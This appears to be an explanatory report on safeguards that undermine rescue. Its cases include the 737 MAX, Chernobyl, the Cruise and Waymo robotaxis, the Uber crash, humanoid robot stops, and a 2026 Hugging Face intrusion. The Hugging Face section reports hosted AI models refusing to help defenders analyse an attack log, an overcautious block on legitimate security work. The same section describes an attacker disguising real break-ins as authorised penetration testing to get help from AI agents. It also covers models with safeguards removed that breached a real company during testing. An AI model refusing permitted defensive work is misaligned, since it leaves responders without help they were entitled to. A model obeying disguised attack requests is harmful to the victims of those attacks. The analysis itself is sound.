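The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, meant to lower the nose if the aircraft pitched up so steeply that it might stall, or lose lift. It did this by changing the trim, the angle of the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, a sensor on the left side of the aircraft failed, and MCAS began to push the nose down although there was no danger of a stall.

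Pilots had a pair of cutout switches as a safeguard against faulty automatic trim. The encyclopedia article *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302* explains that on the MAX, unlike on earlier 737s, both switches disabled all electrical control of the stabiliser. The crew therefore couldn't turn off MCAS without losing the electric trim they needed to bring the nose back up. The only other method was to turn a wheel by hand, which failed because the aircraft was flying too fast, The Independent reported from the preliminary investigation. When the pilots restored power to use the electric trim, they also restored MCAS, which pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

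The cutout switches worked as designed. According to CAPA, an aviation research firm, Ethiopian investigators found that MCAS issued four nose-down commands and that the stabiliser did not respond to some of them, which is consistent with the switches being off. The conflict arose because the switches that blocked the faulty commands also blocked the recovery.

Ethiopian and US investigators disagree about how much this explains. The Ethiopian bureau found that Boeing had given pilots inadequate training on the differences between the MAX and the previous model, and that a warning about disagreement between the sensors did not appear as the manual described. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) argued that the crew should have used the electric trim to counter each nose-down movement, in line with Boeing's bulletin and an emergency order from the US regulator. According to AIN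 (2022), the NTSB believed this would have kept the forces on the control column manageable even after the crew used the cutout switches. The NTSB also objected that the draft report did not examine whether the crew understood how speed increases those forces.

The argument continued after the final report came out in December 2022. NTSB (2023) published further comments, after earlier criticising the report for paying too little attention to human performance. The French BEA also objected. According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian bureau did not incorporate the two agencies' comments or attach them in full, despite their requests. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* treated the design and certification mistakes as long acknowledged, but reported that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance had played an even greater role.

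The two sides differ on whether the crew could have avoided the conflict. If the NTSB is right, pilots who trimmed first and then cut the power would have lost the electric trim only when they no longer urgently needed it. The switches would then be safe for a crew that followed that order. On this flight, the crew had to do so while the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, was falsely active from soon after take-off until just before the crash. The US criticism therefore adds a second cause to the accident but does not remove the conflict. Both agencies had some connection to the dispute, since Boeing is an American company and the Ethiopian state owns the airline.

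Before regulators began to let the MAX fly again in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once each time they indicate a danger, and never push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. Pilots are now less likely to need the cutout switches to stop MCAS.

### Control rods with several jobs

At Chernobyl, the scarce resource was control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow a reactor's chain reaction. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by an International Atomic Energy Agency expert group, known as INSAG-7, describes three functions of the rods. Operators used them to adjust the power and keep it even across a very large core. The rods also had to shut the reactor down in an emergency. Finally, their position affected the reactor's stability, because with few rods in the core, extra steam in the cooling water raised the power, which produced more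 steam.

On 26 April 1986, during a test of the Chernobyl plant's electricity supply, the operators withdrew almost all the control rods to keep the reactor running. In an emergency, the rods would then have to travel some distance before they could absorb many neutrons, and inserting them fully took 18 seconds.

The rods also had a design flaw. Most had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part to keep water out of the channel when the rod was up. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so keeping it out increased the effect of moving the rod. But when a rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out, and the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up. The emergency shutdown could therefore begin by adding reactivity, an effect called "positive scram". According to a timeline in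 Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40, and alarms for a rapid power rise came three seconds later.

INSAG-7 calls the effect of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" but states that nobody knows for certain what started the power surge. A disturbance in the pumps or a burst fuel channel could have caused a similar accident.

This case fits the four kinds of conflict less neatly than the other cases do. A shutdown button that briefly speeds up the reaction is mainly a single safeguard failing. The conflict is between the different uses of the rods, and the graphite flaw made its consequences worse. INSAG-7 criticises the design for placing conflicting requirements on one system. It adds that the position of the rods would have compromised the emergency shutdown even if the rods had been sound.

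Soviet authorities told INSAG that they had replaced the rods with rods that leave no water column at the bottom, and had cut the insertion time to 12 seconds. They also fitted extra fixed absorbers, which made the reactor less sensitive to steam, and added 24 more safety rods in a fast shutdown system that acts within 2.5 seconds. Bypassing the emergency protection now required two keys.

### Comparing the remedies

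Redesign was the most reliable of these remedies because it does not depend on anyone making the right choice during an emergency. Extra absorbers and a dedicated shutdown system reduce how many jobs one set of rods must do. But getting a redesign done before an accident is difficult. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the positive scram effect in 1983. The chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes, but made none. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

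A fixed priority between commands is much simpler, and it suits a case like Überlingen because TCAS is nearly always the better guide in the last seconds before a collision. The TCAS computers exchange data directly, while a controller has to notice the danger, choose a manoeuvre and explain it by radio. A fixed priority would not work for the cockpit door, because always giving the person inside the final say lets a suicidal pilot lock out a colleague, and giving it to the person outside lets in a hijacker who has the code.

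BEA's review of earlier cases shows that the person endangering a flight can be inside or outside the cockpit. In 2013, a captain of the Mozambican airline LAM was alone in the cockpit when a descent to the ground was selected. The recorder captured knocking and calls from outside, and 33 people died. In 2012, a JetBlue captain who had become severely disturbed left the cockpit and then tried to enter his code to return. Passengers restrained him, and the first officer landed safely with the help of an off-duty captain.

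The two-person rule puts a second person in the cockpit who can judge the situation and open the door, so no one has to decide in advance whether it should open. The rule was quick to introduce, and EASA's task force reported no known incidents from its earlier use in other countries. BEA thought it would make suicide more difficult but not impossible. In Morocco in 1994, a captain deliberately crashed an aircraft with the co-pilot beside him, killing 44 people. Letting another person into the cockpit is also a security risk.

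Each of the three blocked rescues involved an override that proved inadequate. The Germanwings door had an emergency code, but the man causing the danger could cancel it. Piper Alpha's pumps had manual switches, but someone had to reach the pumps during the fire to use them. The 737 MAX had cutout switches that overrode MCAS, but they disabled too much. An override can pass a routine test and still fail in an emergency that removes the person, access or power it depends on.

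### What investigations can show

Investigations are best at showing how an accident happened. BFU recovered the Tupolev's TCAS computer, which had also stored data received from the Boeing, and could compare both aircraft's advisories with their movements at intervals of about two seconds. No calculation of error rates would have shown that a crew might obey the first of two orders and treat the second as a confusing remark rather than an order.

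Investigations can't show how often the same safeguards save lives. Investigators study a flight because something went wrong, so they don't see the cases where a reinforced door deterred a hijacker. BEA searched for accidents and incidents since 1980 that involved deliberate or mentally disturbed crew members, and found 12. The list excludes terrorist attacks, so it can't be used to weigh the door's benefits against its harms. BEA nevertheless judged attacks from outside to be the greater threat. It considered fingerprint locks, keys for pilots to carry out of the cockpit, and moving the door so that the toilet was on the pilots' side. It recommended none of these, since each would either weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit. BEA may well be right, but it relied on judgement rather than a measured rate. Reports on robotaxi crashes also leave out the crashes that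 stopping prevented.

Investigators also depend on the information others give them. The chairman of a later Soviet inquiry into Chernobyl told Nuclear Engineering International that the institutes that designed the reactor had refused to hand over diagnostic data. Even a thorough report can have gaps. *Final Report*, a re-analysis of the Überlingen evidence, found minor ambiguities and inconsistencies in the English version of BFU's report.

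### How conclusions change afterwards

The expert group that wrote INSAG-7 had published an earlier report on Chernobyl in 1986. That report relied on Soviet experts, who put almost all the blame on the operators and did not mention the flaw in the rods. In 1992, INSAG-7 withdrew several of the accusations. No rule had prohibited running the reactor at low power, and the operators had permission to disable the emergency cooling system.

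INSAG-7 reversed the 1986 report's claim that an automatic shutdown, which the operators had blocked, would have saved the reactor. That shutdown would have inserted the same faulty rods, and INSAG-7 concluded that it might well have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier. Investigators who assume that every safeguard helps can mistake a harmless decision to disable one for the cause of a disaster.

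The group still put some blame on the operators, whose critical actions it considered "most ill judged", especially changing the test procedure on the spot. In Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, disputed the explanation of the pumps in the group's second account. He argued that the fall in water flow was small enough for the automatic regulator to handle.

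New evidence caused much of this change. Hindsight is a separate problem, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. The discovery at Ignalina and the audit of Piper Alpha's pumps, both from 1983, now look like obvious warnings. To judge how unreasonable it was to ignore them, we would need to know how many similar warnings engineers had received and how many of those were not followed by an accident. Accident reports seldom include those numbers.

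Hindsight can also distort the remedy by focusing attention on the most recent disaster. After September 2001, regulators strengthened cockpit doors against outside attackers. A Germanwings co-pilot later used one of these doors to keep the captain out while he deliberately crashed the plane. Weakening the doors in response could have repeated the mistake by making it easier for outside attackers to get in.

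## Reports on vehicles and robots for which stopping was dangerous

Engineers usually design an automated vehicle to stop when something goes wrong. This can be dangerous, even though a stopped car can't run into anything and stopping therefore seems a much easier choice for a car than for an airliner. In San Francisco, automated cars have stopped with a person underneath them and with an ambulance behind them.

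### The minimal risk condition

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that SAE J3016, the standard that defines an automated vehicle's "minimal risk condition", requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be minimal, and the standard excludes safety from its scope.

In a filing with California's utilities regulator, the robotaxi company Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, ranked its cars' malfunctions by how much driving ability remained (Cruise, 2024). With a moderately serious fault, a car could still pull over. With a worse one, it slowed gradually while avoiding intersections and other high-risk places. If it had lost its main driving system, it stopped quickly in its lane. The ranking covered only faults in the car, not what was happening around it.

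Stopping usually helps because slower crashes do less damage and a stationary car gives people time to work out what is wrong. It helps much less if the car stops where others urgently need to pass. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition of a "minimal risk condition", so that not every stop would qualify. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a vehicle that pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 of the SAE scale, where the system relies on a human to take over, rather than level 4, where it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

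### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against a "Do Not Walk" signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise later commissioned two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Koopman combined the timelines from both investigations.

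| Seconds from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and classes the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
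| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds put the car in a degraded state, and it begins to stop again |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The car's software chose its response to a collision partly by estimating which side of the car had been hit. A frontal collision with a person would have led to an emergency stop. The software treated a side collision as less severe, and the car was supposed to move to the outermost lane and stop there. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only the woman's raised leg. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

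The car would not have needed to move even after a side collision, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. It concludes that an attentive human driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

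The pullover was itself a safeguard, meant to get a damaged car out of the way of other traffic, including emergency vehicles. Here it undid the protection that the first stop had given the woman under the car. Another safeguard, meant for mechanical faults, ended the dragging. The car never detected that someone was trapped, but it stopped because its wheels were turning at different rates. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

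Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over, too soon for them to help. Koopman thinks a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision, despite public pressure to keep the roads clear. He suspects this pressure contributed to the design, since Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic.

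Exponent found that the first impact might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman. Koopman emphasizes a calculation in Exponent's report showing that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact. This difference matters for judging the car's driving, but neither Koopman nor Exponent defends the second movement.

The evidence comes largely from Cruise. Exponent relied on the company's data and could not guarantee that they were complete, and the published version has many redactions. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Caution is justified because Cruise showed journalists a video that left out the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's first meetings with state and federal vehicle regulators the next day, but nobody mentioned it there.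 Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise set out to mislead the regulators. Staff had played the full video, or tried to despite connection problems, and expected the regulators to see the dragging without being told about it.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise updated the software and filed a recall of 950 vehicles in November 2023.

### Waymo and the dark traffic signals

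Waiting for a human, as Koopman recommends after a collision, works if few cars need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, many cars needed help at once because a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. When a car is uncertain, it can request confirmation from a remote assistant that it should proceed, and it waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published days after the outage, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delays left some cars standing at intersections. Waymo had introduced the check out of caution early in its deployment, and the check had worked in smaller outages.

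An example with invented numbers shows how such a check can fail suddenly. Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants, and each request takes half a minute, so the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car drives for 30 minutes between requests, the fleet makes about 26 requests a minute and hardly any car has to wait for an assistant. Suppose an outage then cuts the driving time between requests to 15 minutes. If the assistants could answer promptly, the fleet would make about 52 requests a minute, more than they can handle. The queue grows until only 600 cars are driving, because 600 cars that each send a request every 15 minutes make exactly 40 requests a minute. The other 200 are stopped, each for about five minutes at a time. Halving the driving time between requests has raised the delay tenfold, from half a minute to five minutes.

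Testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal this problem, because the assistant would answer immediately. The example is also optimistic, since it assumes that waiting cars don't block each other. In San Francisco, robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. Smith points out that the assistants might then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. He also suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone.

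Waymo (2026), a filing with the state utilities regulator, reports that 829 of the company's cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops. The total includes stops for ordinary congestion and other causes, but even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than four dark signals for each long stop.

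SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. Its summary of a city hearing refers to "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops rather than the number of cars.

### Effects on emergency services

Three of these cars are known to have hindered the fire department. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA filed for itself and the city's emergency services, describes each incident. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews. Another stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A third blocked a fire department vehicle on its way to an active fire in Chinatown, although the city had sent robotaxi companies a message as soon as it dispatched the first crew, telling them to avoid the area.

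Waymo had a telephone hotline for such cases, but it was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes. The calls took up dispatchers' time on a day when they received about 40% more emergency calls than usual. At the hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had slowed the hotline. So the confirmation check, meant to keep cars from entering an intersection unsafely, also weakened the hotline, which was a safeguard for removing cars that were in the way.

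Waymo suspended its ride service at 5:55 p.m., which stopped new trips but did not clear the streets. The city received the most reports about Waymo's cars between 6 and 8 p.m. The company's facilities had also lost power, so it had begun returning cars to its depot at about 3 p.m.

The harm the cars did is hard to determine because the outage itself caused gridlock and the city's filing does not include the outcome for the ambulance's patient. The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes many cases are missing because its staff collected these reports while handling an emergency. Waymo at first claimed that its count of stoppages was confidential, then released the total. At the hearing in March 2026, it still declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many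 cars it had for each remote assistant. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether it had too few assistants or used them badly.

Mass Transit magazine reported that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and thought that giving the vehicles more power to act could have resolved the jams.

### What changed in 2026

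Waymo's main change was to let itself mark a region as having a blackout, so that its cars ask for confirmation less often there. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. Asking less often shortens the queue, but the cars then cross more intersections without a human check. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the assistants had been catching real mistakes.

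Companies could also add capacity. According to CalMatters, a version of California's Senate Bill 1246 would require them to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. In the invented example, having 30 assistants instead of 20 would remove the backlog. But if the cars sent requests every five minutes, the company would need more than 70 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

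In April 2026, California adopted new rules that focus on emergency responders, described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Local officials can close an area electronically, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Some provisions took effect immediately, and others take effect later.

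These powers help only if the cars can still move. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock around San Francisco's fireworks. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that idling cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. The manual overrides may also have failed. In a letter quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor cited reports that they "did not work as designed". The mayor asked the state to require a working override and proof that the vehicles can handle large incidents.

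Senate Bill 1246 has since become law. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the law fines a company up to $10,000 when its vehicle blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires remote drivers and local support from 2028. The 30-minute threshold would have covered the delayed ambulance, but a much shorter delay can matter to someone in cardiac arrest. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas also introduced licensing and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders.

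Regulators can't simply require the cars to stop less, because failing to stop can also be dangerous. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from its freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard", after they drove through construction zones where they should have stopped or gone another way (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). In the same week, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because cars had become stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

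### Uber's suppressed braking

Braking hard for no reason is also dangerous, because the car may be hit from behind. Uber's attempt to prevent unnecessary braking weakened its test cars' response to real danger.

On 18 March 2018, one of those cars, a modified Volvo with a safety operator at the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In its 2019 report, the NTSB found that the automated system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classed her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times. Each time the class changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road.

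The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second after detecting such a danger, so that the system could check that the danger was real and the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because the experimental software raised false alarms that could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. At 43 mph, a car travels about 63 feet in a second. When the delay ended, the system sounded a warning and began only a gentle slowdown, because its design reserved full braking for collisions that braking could still prevent.

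The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's design disabled it whenever the automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the car's brake controller had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before hitting her in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the results suggest that the disabled braking could well have saved her.

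Uber relied on the operator to make up for both decisions. She was watching a television programme on her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one. After the crash, it removed the one-second delay and arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to stay on while Uber's own system drove.

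### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Unlike a car, a two-legged robot can fall on someone nearby when its power is cut, because it balances by constantly adjusting its motors. Some wheeled robots have the same problem. A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor can release about 600 joules as it falls, as much as a 70 kg weight dropped from that height.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

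| Category | What the machine does | Effect on a two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors immediately | It collapses unless something holds it up |
| 1 | Makes a controlled stop, then cuts power | It can sit or kneel first if its controls still work |
| 2 | Makes a controlled stop and keeps power on | It can stay balanced, but it can also still move |

Category 1 seems the best choice when the robot's controls work, but people often press an emergency stop because the controls have failed, and a robot moving wildly may be unable to kneel. Waiting for it to try also prolongs the danger to someone whose hand is caught in a joint. Category 0 frees the hand sooner but may drop the robot on its owner. A designer could reduce the conflict with brakes that lock the joints, a lighter body, or a rule that keeps people farther away than the robot is tall. Distance is the most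 reliable of these where it is practical, but a robot meant to help people in and out of bed has to be close to them.

Existing standards were mostly developed for machines that stay put without power. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was developed for arms fixed to a base, and its 2025 revision did not settle how a walking robot should stop. In 2025, an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. That year, an IEEE study group on humanoid robots also identified stability as an area that needed new standards. The same issue arises in machinery law, which requires that emergency stops not create additional risks. The argument that this conflict exists is based more on mechanics than on injury records, since few such robots have worked close to the public for long.

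### The crashes that stopping prevents

Waymo's crash data support at least part of the argument that, despite these cases, stopping prevents far more harm than it causes. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Maxwell (2026) notes in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that the company still reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have.

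Serious crashes are rare, so the 85% figure has a wide confidence interval, from 39% to 99%. Even the low end would be a large improvement. The study can't show much about deaths, because there is only a little over one death per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Its authors work for the company, and the result depends on how they estimated the human crash rate, including crashes that people never reported to the police.

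A larger problem is that these figures measure the whole driving system, not the decision to stop. Waymo cars may crash less because they keep to the speed limit and have no human driver who might be drunk. The figures also omit harm that a stopped car causes without a crash. If a stationary robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death doesn't appear in the comparison.

A low overall injury rate can also hide a serious flaw in a rare situation. Quinn Emanuel reported that Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before October 2023 without injuring a pedestrian. That record showed almost nothing about what a car would do with someone underneath it.

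The crash data are a good reason to keep stopping as the default, but they aren't enough to determine when a car should stay where it is, pull over or drive on. That requires comparing the results of each choice in similar situations. California's new rules require companies to report when their vehicles become immobilised. If those reports include the duration and location of each stop, as San Francisco has requested, researchers could match them with ambulance and fire records and estimate how much delay the stopped cars cause.

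## Reports on software services that blocked responders or failed when switched off

The stopped cars in San Francisco physically blocked emergency crews. A hosted AI model can also delay the response to a computer break-in by refusing to examine the evidence. This happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### Refusals during a break-in

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion into part of the company's production systems that left a log of more than 17,000 events. The responders wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They first sent the log to frontier models hosted by other companies, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. The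 responders then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on their own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

The disclosure doesn't name the models that refused. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, a later and more detailed account names Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic, and does not mention refusals by OpenAI's models. The disclosure also doesn't specify whether a separate misuse filter stopped the requests or the models declined because of their training. The remedy depends on which happened, because a provider can switch off a filter for a trusted customer, but a customer who runs into trained refusals needs a different model.

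On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder had been its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, during an internal test of their hacking ability. To measure the most they could do, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and left off the classifiers that normally block it. The models that Hugging Face first asked for help, by contrast, had their safeguards fully on. Their refusals didn't depend on who the attacker was, because a human criminal's log would have contained the same sort of material.

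In this conflict, one safeguard blocks an action that another needs. Until responders know which credentials an intruder has touched, they must either replace all of them or risk missing one that still works. The block also meant that the analysis ran on Hugging Face's own machines, so neither the attack data nor the credentials in it went to anyone else, which the company welcomed. Keeping the data in-house would be a reason to analyse such a log locally even if the hosted models had accepted it.

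### How much the refusals delayed the response

Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, says that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the response. Neither Bianco nor Hugging Face's disclosure gives the length of the delay. Trying the hosted models and then setting up another one must have taken some time, but it could have been twenty minutes or most of a day. Hugging Face's comparison of hours with days can't be used to estimate the delay, because it compares AI analysis with the usual methods, not GLM-5.2 with a hosted model that had completed the analysis.

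It is also unclear whether the delay did any damage. OpenAI says that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity, and had begun containing it, when the two companies' teams first spoke. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's responders reviewed. He reports that the intrusion lasted about four days and that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because the responders could not tell leftover test code from real malware. Faster analysis might have avoided some of that work, but Lee thinks rebuilding from clean copies is better than reconstructing an attack from evidence that the attacking model may have partly made up.

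Another organisation might have lost much more time. As Bianco points out, Hugging Face is in the business of hosting open-weight models and could switch to one at short notice. A hospital's security team might have no second model and have to go back to working by hand.

Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. Lee agrees, and warns that a procedure for requesting exceptions from a provider is no substitute for a model the team has already tested. Bianco is more critical of the safeguards and calls them "a bug" when they affect security teams. He wants teams to track how often their models refuse, and to have either a fallback or a model that doesn't refuse.

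Some of these critics have a commercial interest in the question. Cisco sells security products, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded to OpenAI's announcement by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison sees the incident as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software less secure. The incident shows that the conflict is real, but measuring how often hosted models refuse defenders would require tests with many requests.

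### Why providers don't take a defender's word for it

A responder can truthfully tell the model that the attack has already happened and that the log is evidence, but an attacker can make the same claim. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* describes a case from a report by OpenAnalysis, whose investigators recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a compromised server. The attacker had worded requests to make real break-ins look like authorised penetration testing, in which a company has someone attack its own systems to find weaknesses. VPN Central's account is second-hand, but the tactic is one an attacker would easily think of.

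A claimed identity is weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people send a model attack logs or malicious code, and 900 are defenders and 100 are attackers. If they all say they are defenders, the claim doesn't help the provider tell them apart, and the chance that any one of them is an attacker is still 10%. That is well above the ordinary-day threshold of about 1% calculated earlier, so the provider should block all of them.

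Now suppose the provider checks identities in advance, and 90% of the defenders pass but only 1% of the attackers do. The verified group has 810 defenders and one attacker, so the chance that any one member is an attacker is about 0.12%, and the provider should let the group through.

But the check makes things worse for defenders who haven't passed it, because as more defenders enrol, attackers make up a larger share of those who haven't. The unverified group now has 90 defenders and 99 attackers, so an unverified user has a 52% chance of being an attacker. In an emergency like the earlier example, where the threshold was about 33%, the provider should have let everyone through before the check existed. Now it should block the unverified group, including 90 defenders who may need help urgently.

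Whether filters on hosted models are worth this trouble depends partly on what attackers can use instead. Bianco argues that the filters don't hinder attackers, because they can download a model with far fewer restrictions, and that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability. If so, filters on hosted models get in defenders' way while doing little to stop attackers. The OpenAnalysis case is some evidence against this, because the attacker used hosted models despite having to disguise the requests. This suggests that hosted models were still better or more convenient than the alternatives.

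### What verified access offers

OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for verified defenders, after the break-in, according to its account of the incident. In August 2026 the company expanded Daybreak, its cyber defence programme, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes two tiers, Blue and Red, and a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber that helps more readily with authorised vulnerability research. Only approved users can use it. Moon (2026) explains in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that the higher tier has the more advanced model. On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI invites defenders to apply and offers $1 billion in credits.

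Verified access replaces many hurried judgements about requests with one careful judgement about the user. It suits a security company that analyses malicious code every day, but is much less useful to an organisation that first needs such help during a break-in. It also leaves the customer dependent on an outside provider, and it doesn't solve the problem of sending stolen credentials to another company.

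Verification also makes the customer's account more valuable to steal. A breach in October 2026 at OpenCode, which makes a widely used AI agent for programmers, shows how a thief might get into one. OpenCode's Console service lets a team share access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It stores the secret keys that identify the customer to each provider, so that team members never see them. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the company's email telling affected customers that someone had gained access to an old system OpenCode was shutting down, and that the keys "may have been exposed". OpenCode said 1.4% of Console users were affected.

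Poireault quotes no statement from the company about a model refusing to help its responders, so this is not a second case like Hugging Face's. It is relevant to the remedy because if a provider relaxes its filters for a verified customer and recognises that customer only by a key, anyone who steals the key also gets the relaxed filters. Providers could reduce the risk by also checking where a request comes from, though an incident may force responders to work from unfamiliar machines.

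Cancelling an exposed key shuts out the thief, but it also stops every system that uses the key, which could include the customer's own security monitoring. Poireault reports a software security firm's advice to create replacement keys before cancelling the old ones. This shortens the interruption but gives the thief a little more time.

### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare had the same difficulty switching off one thing without losing others, but on a much larger scale. Its network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up delivery and filtering out attacks. It had two major outages in late 2025. Both began with work on a protective system, and neither involved attackers.

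Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, an automated program. Website owners can use the scores to decide which visitors to block. The model needs a file listing the traits it should consider, and Cloudflare replaces this file every few minutes to keep up with new kinds of bot. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database to make it more secure and reliable. A query that built the file then began to return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software that read it could accept no more than 200. The duplicates pushed the file over this limit, according to Cloudflare's (2025) post-mortem, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*.

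The effects differed between services.

| Service | What it did when the file or a related system failed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Newer traffic software | Returned errors | Visitors could not reach the websites |
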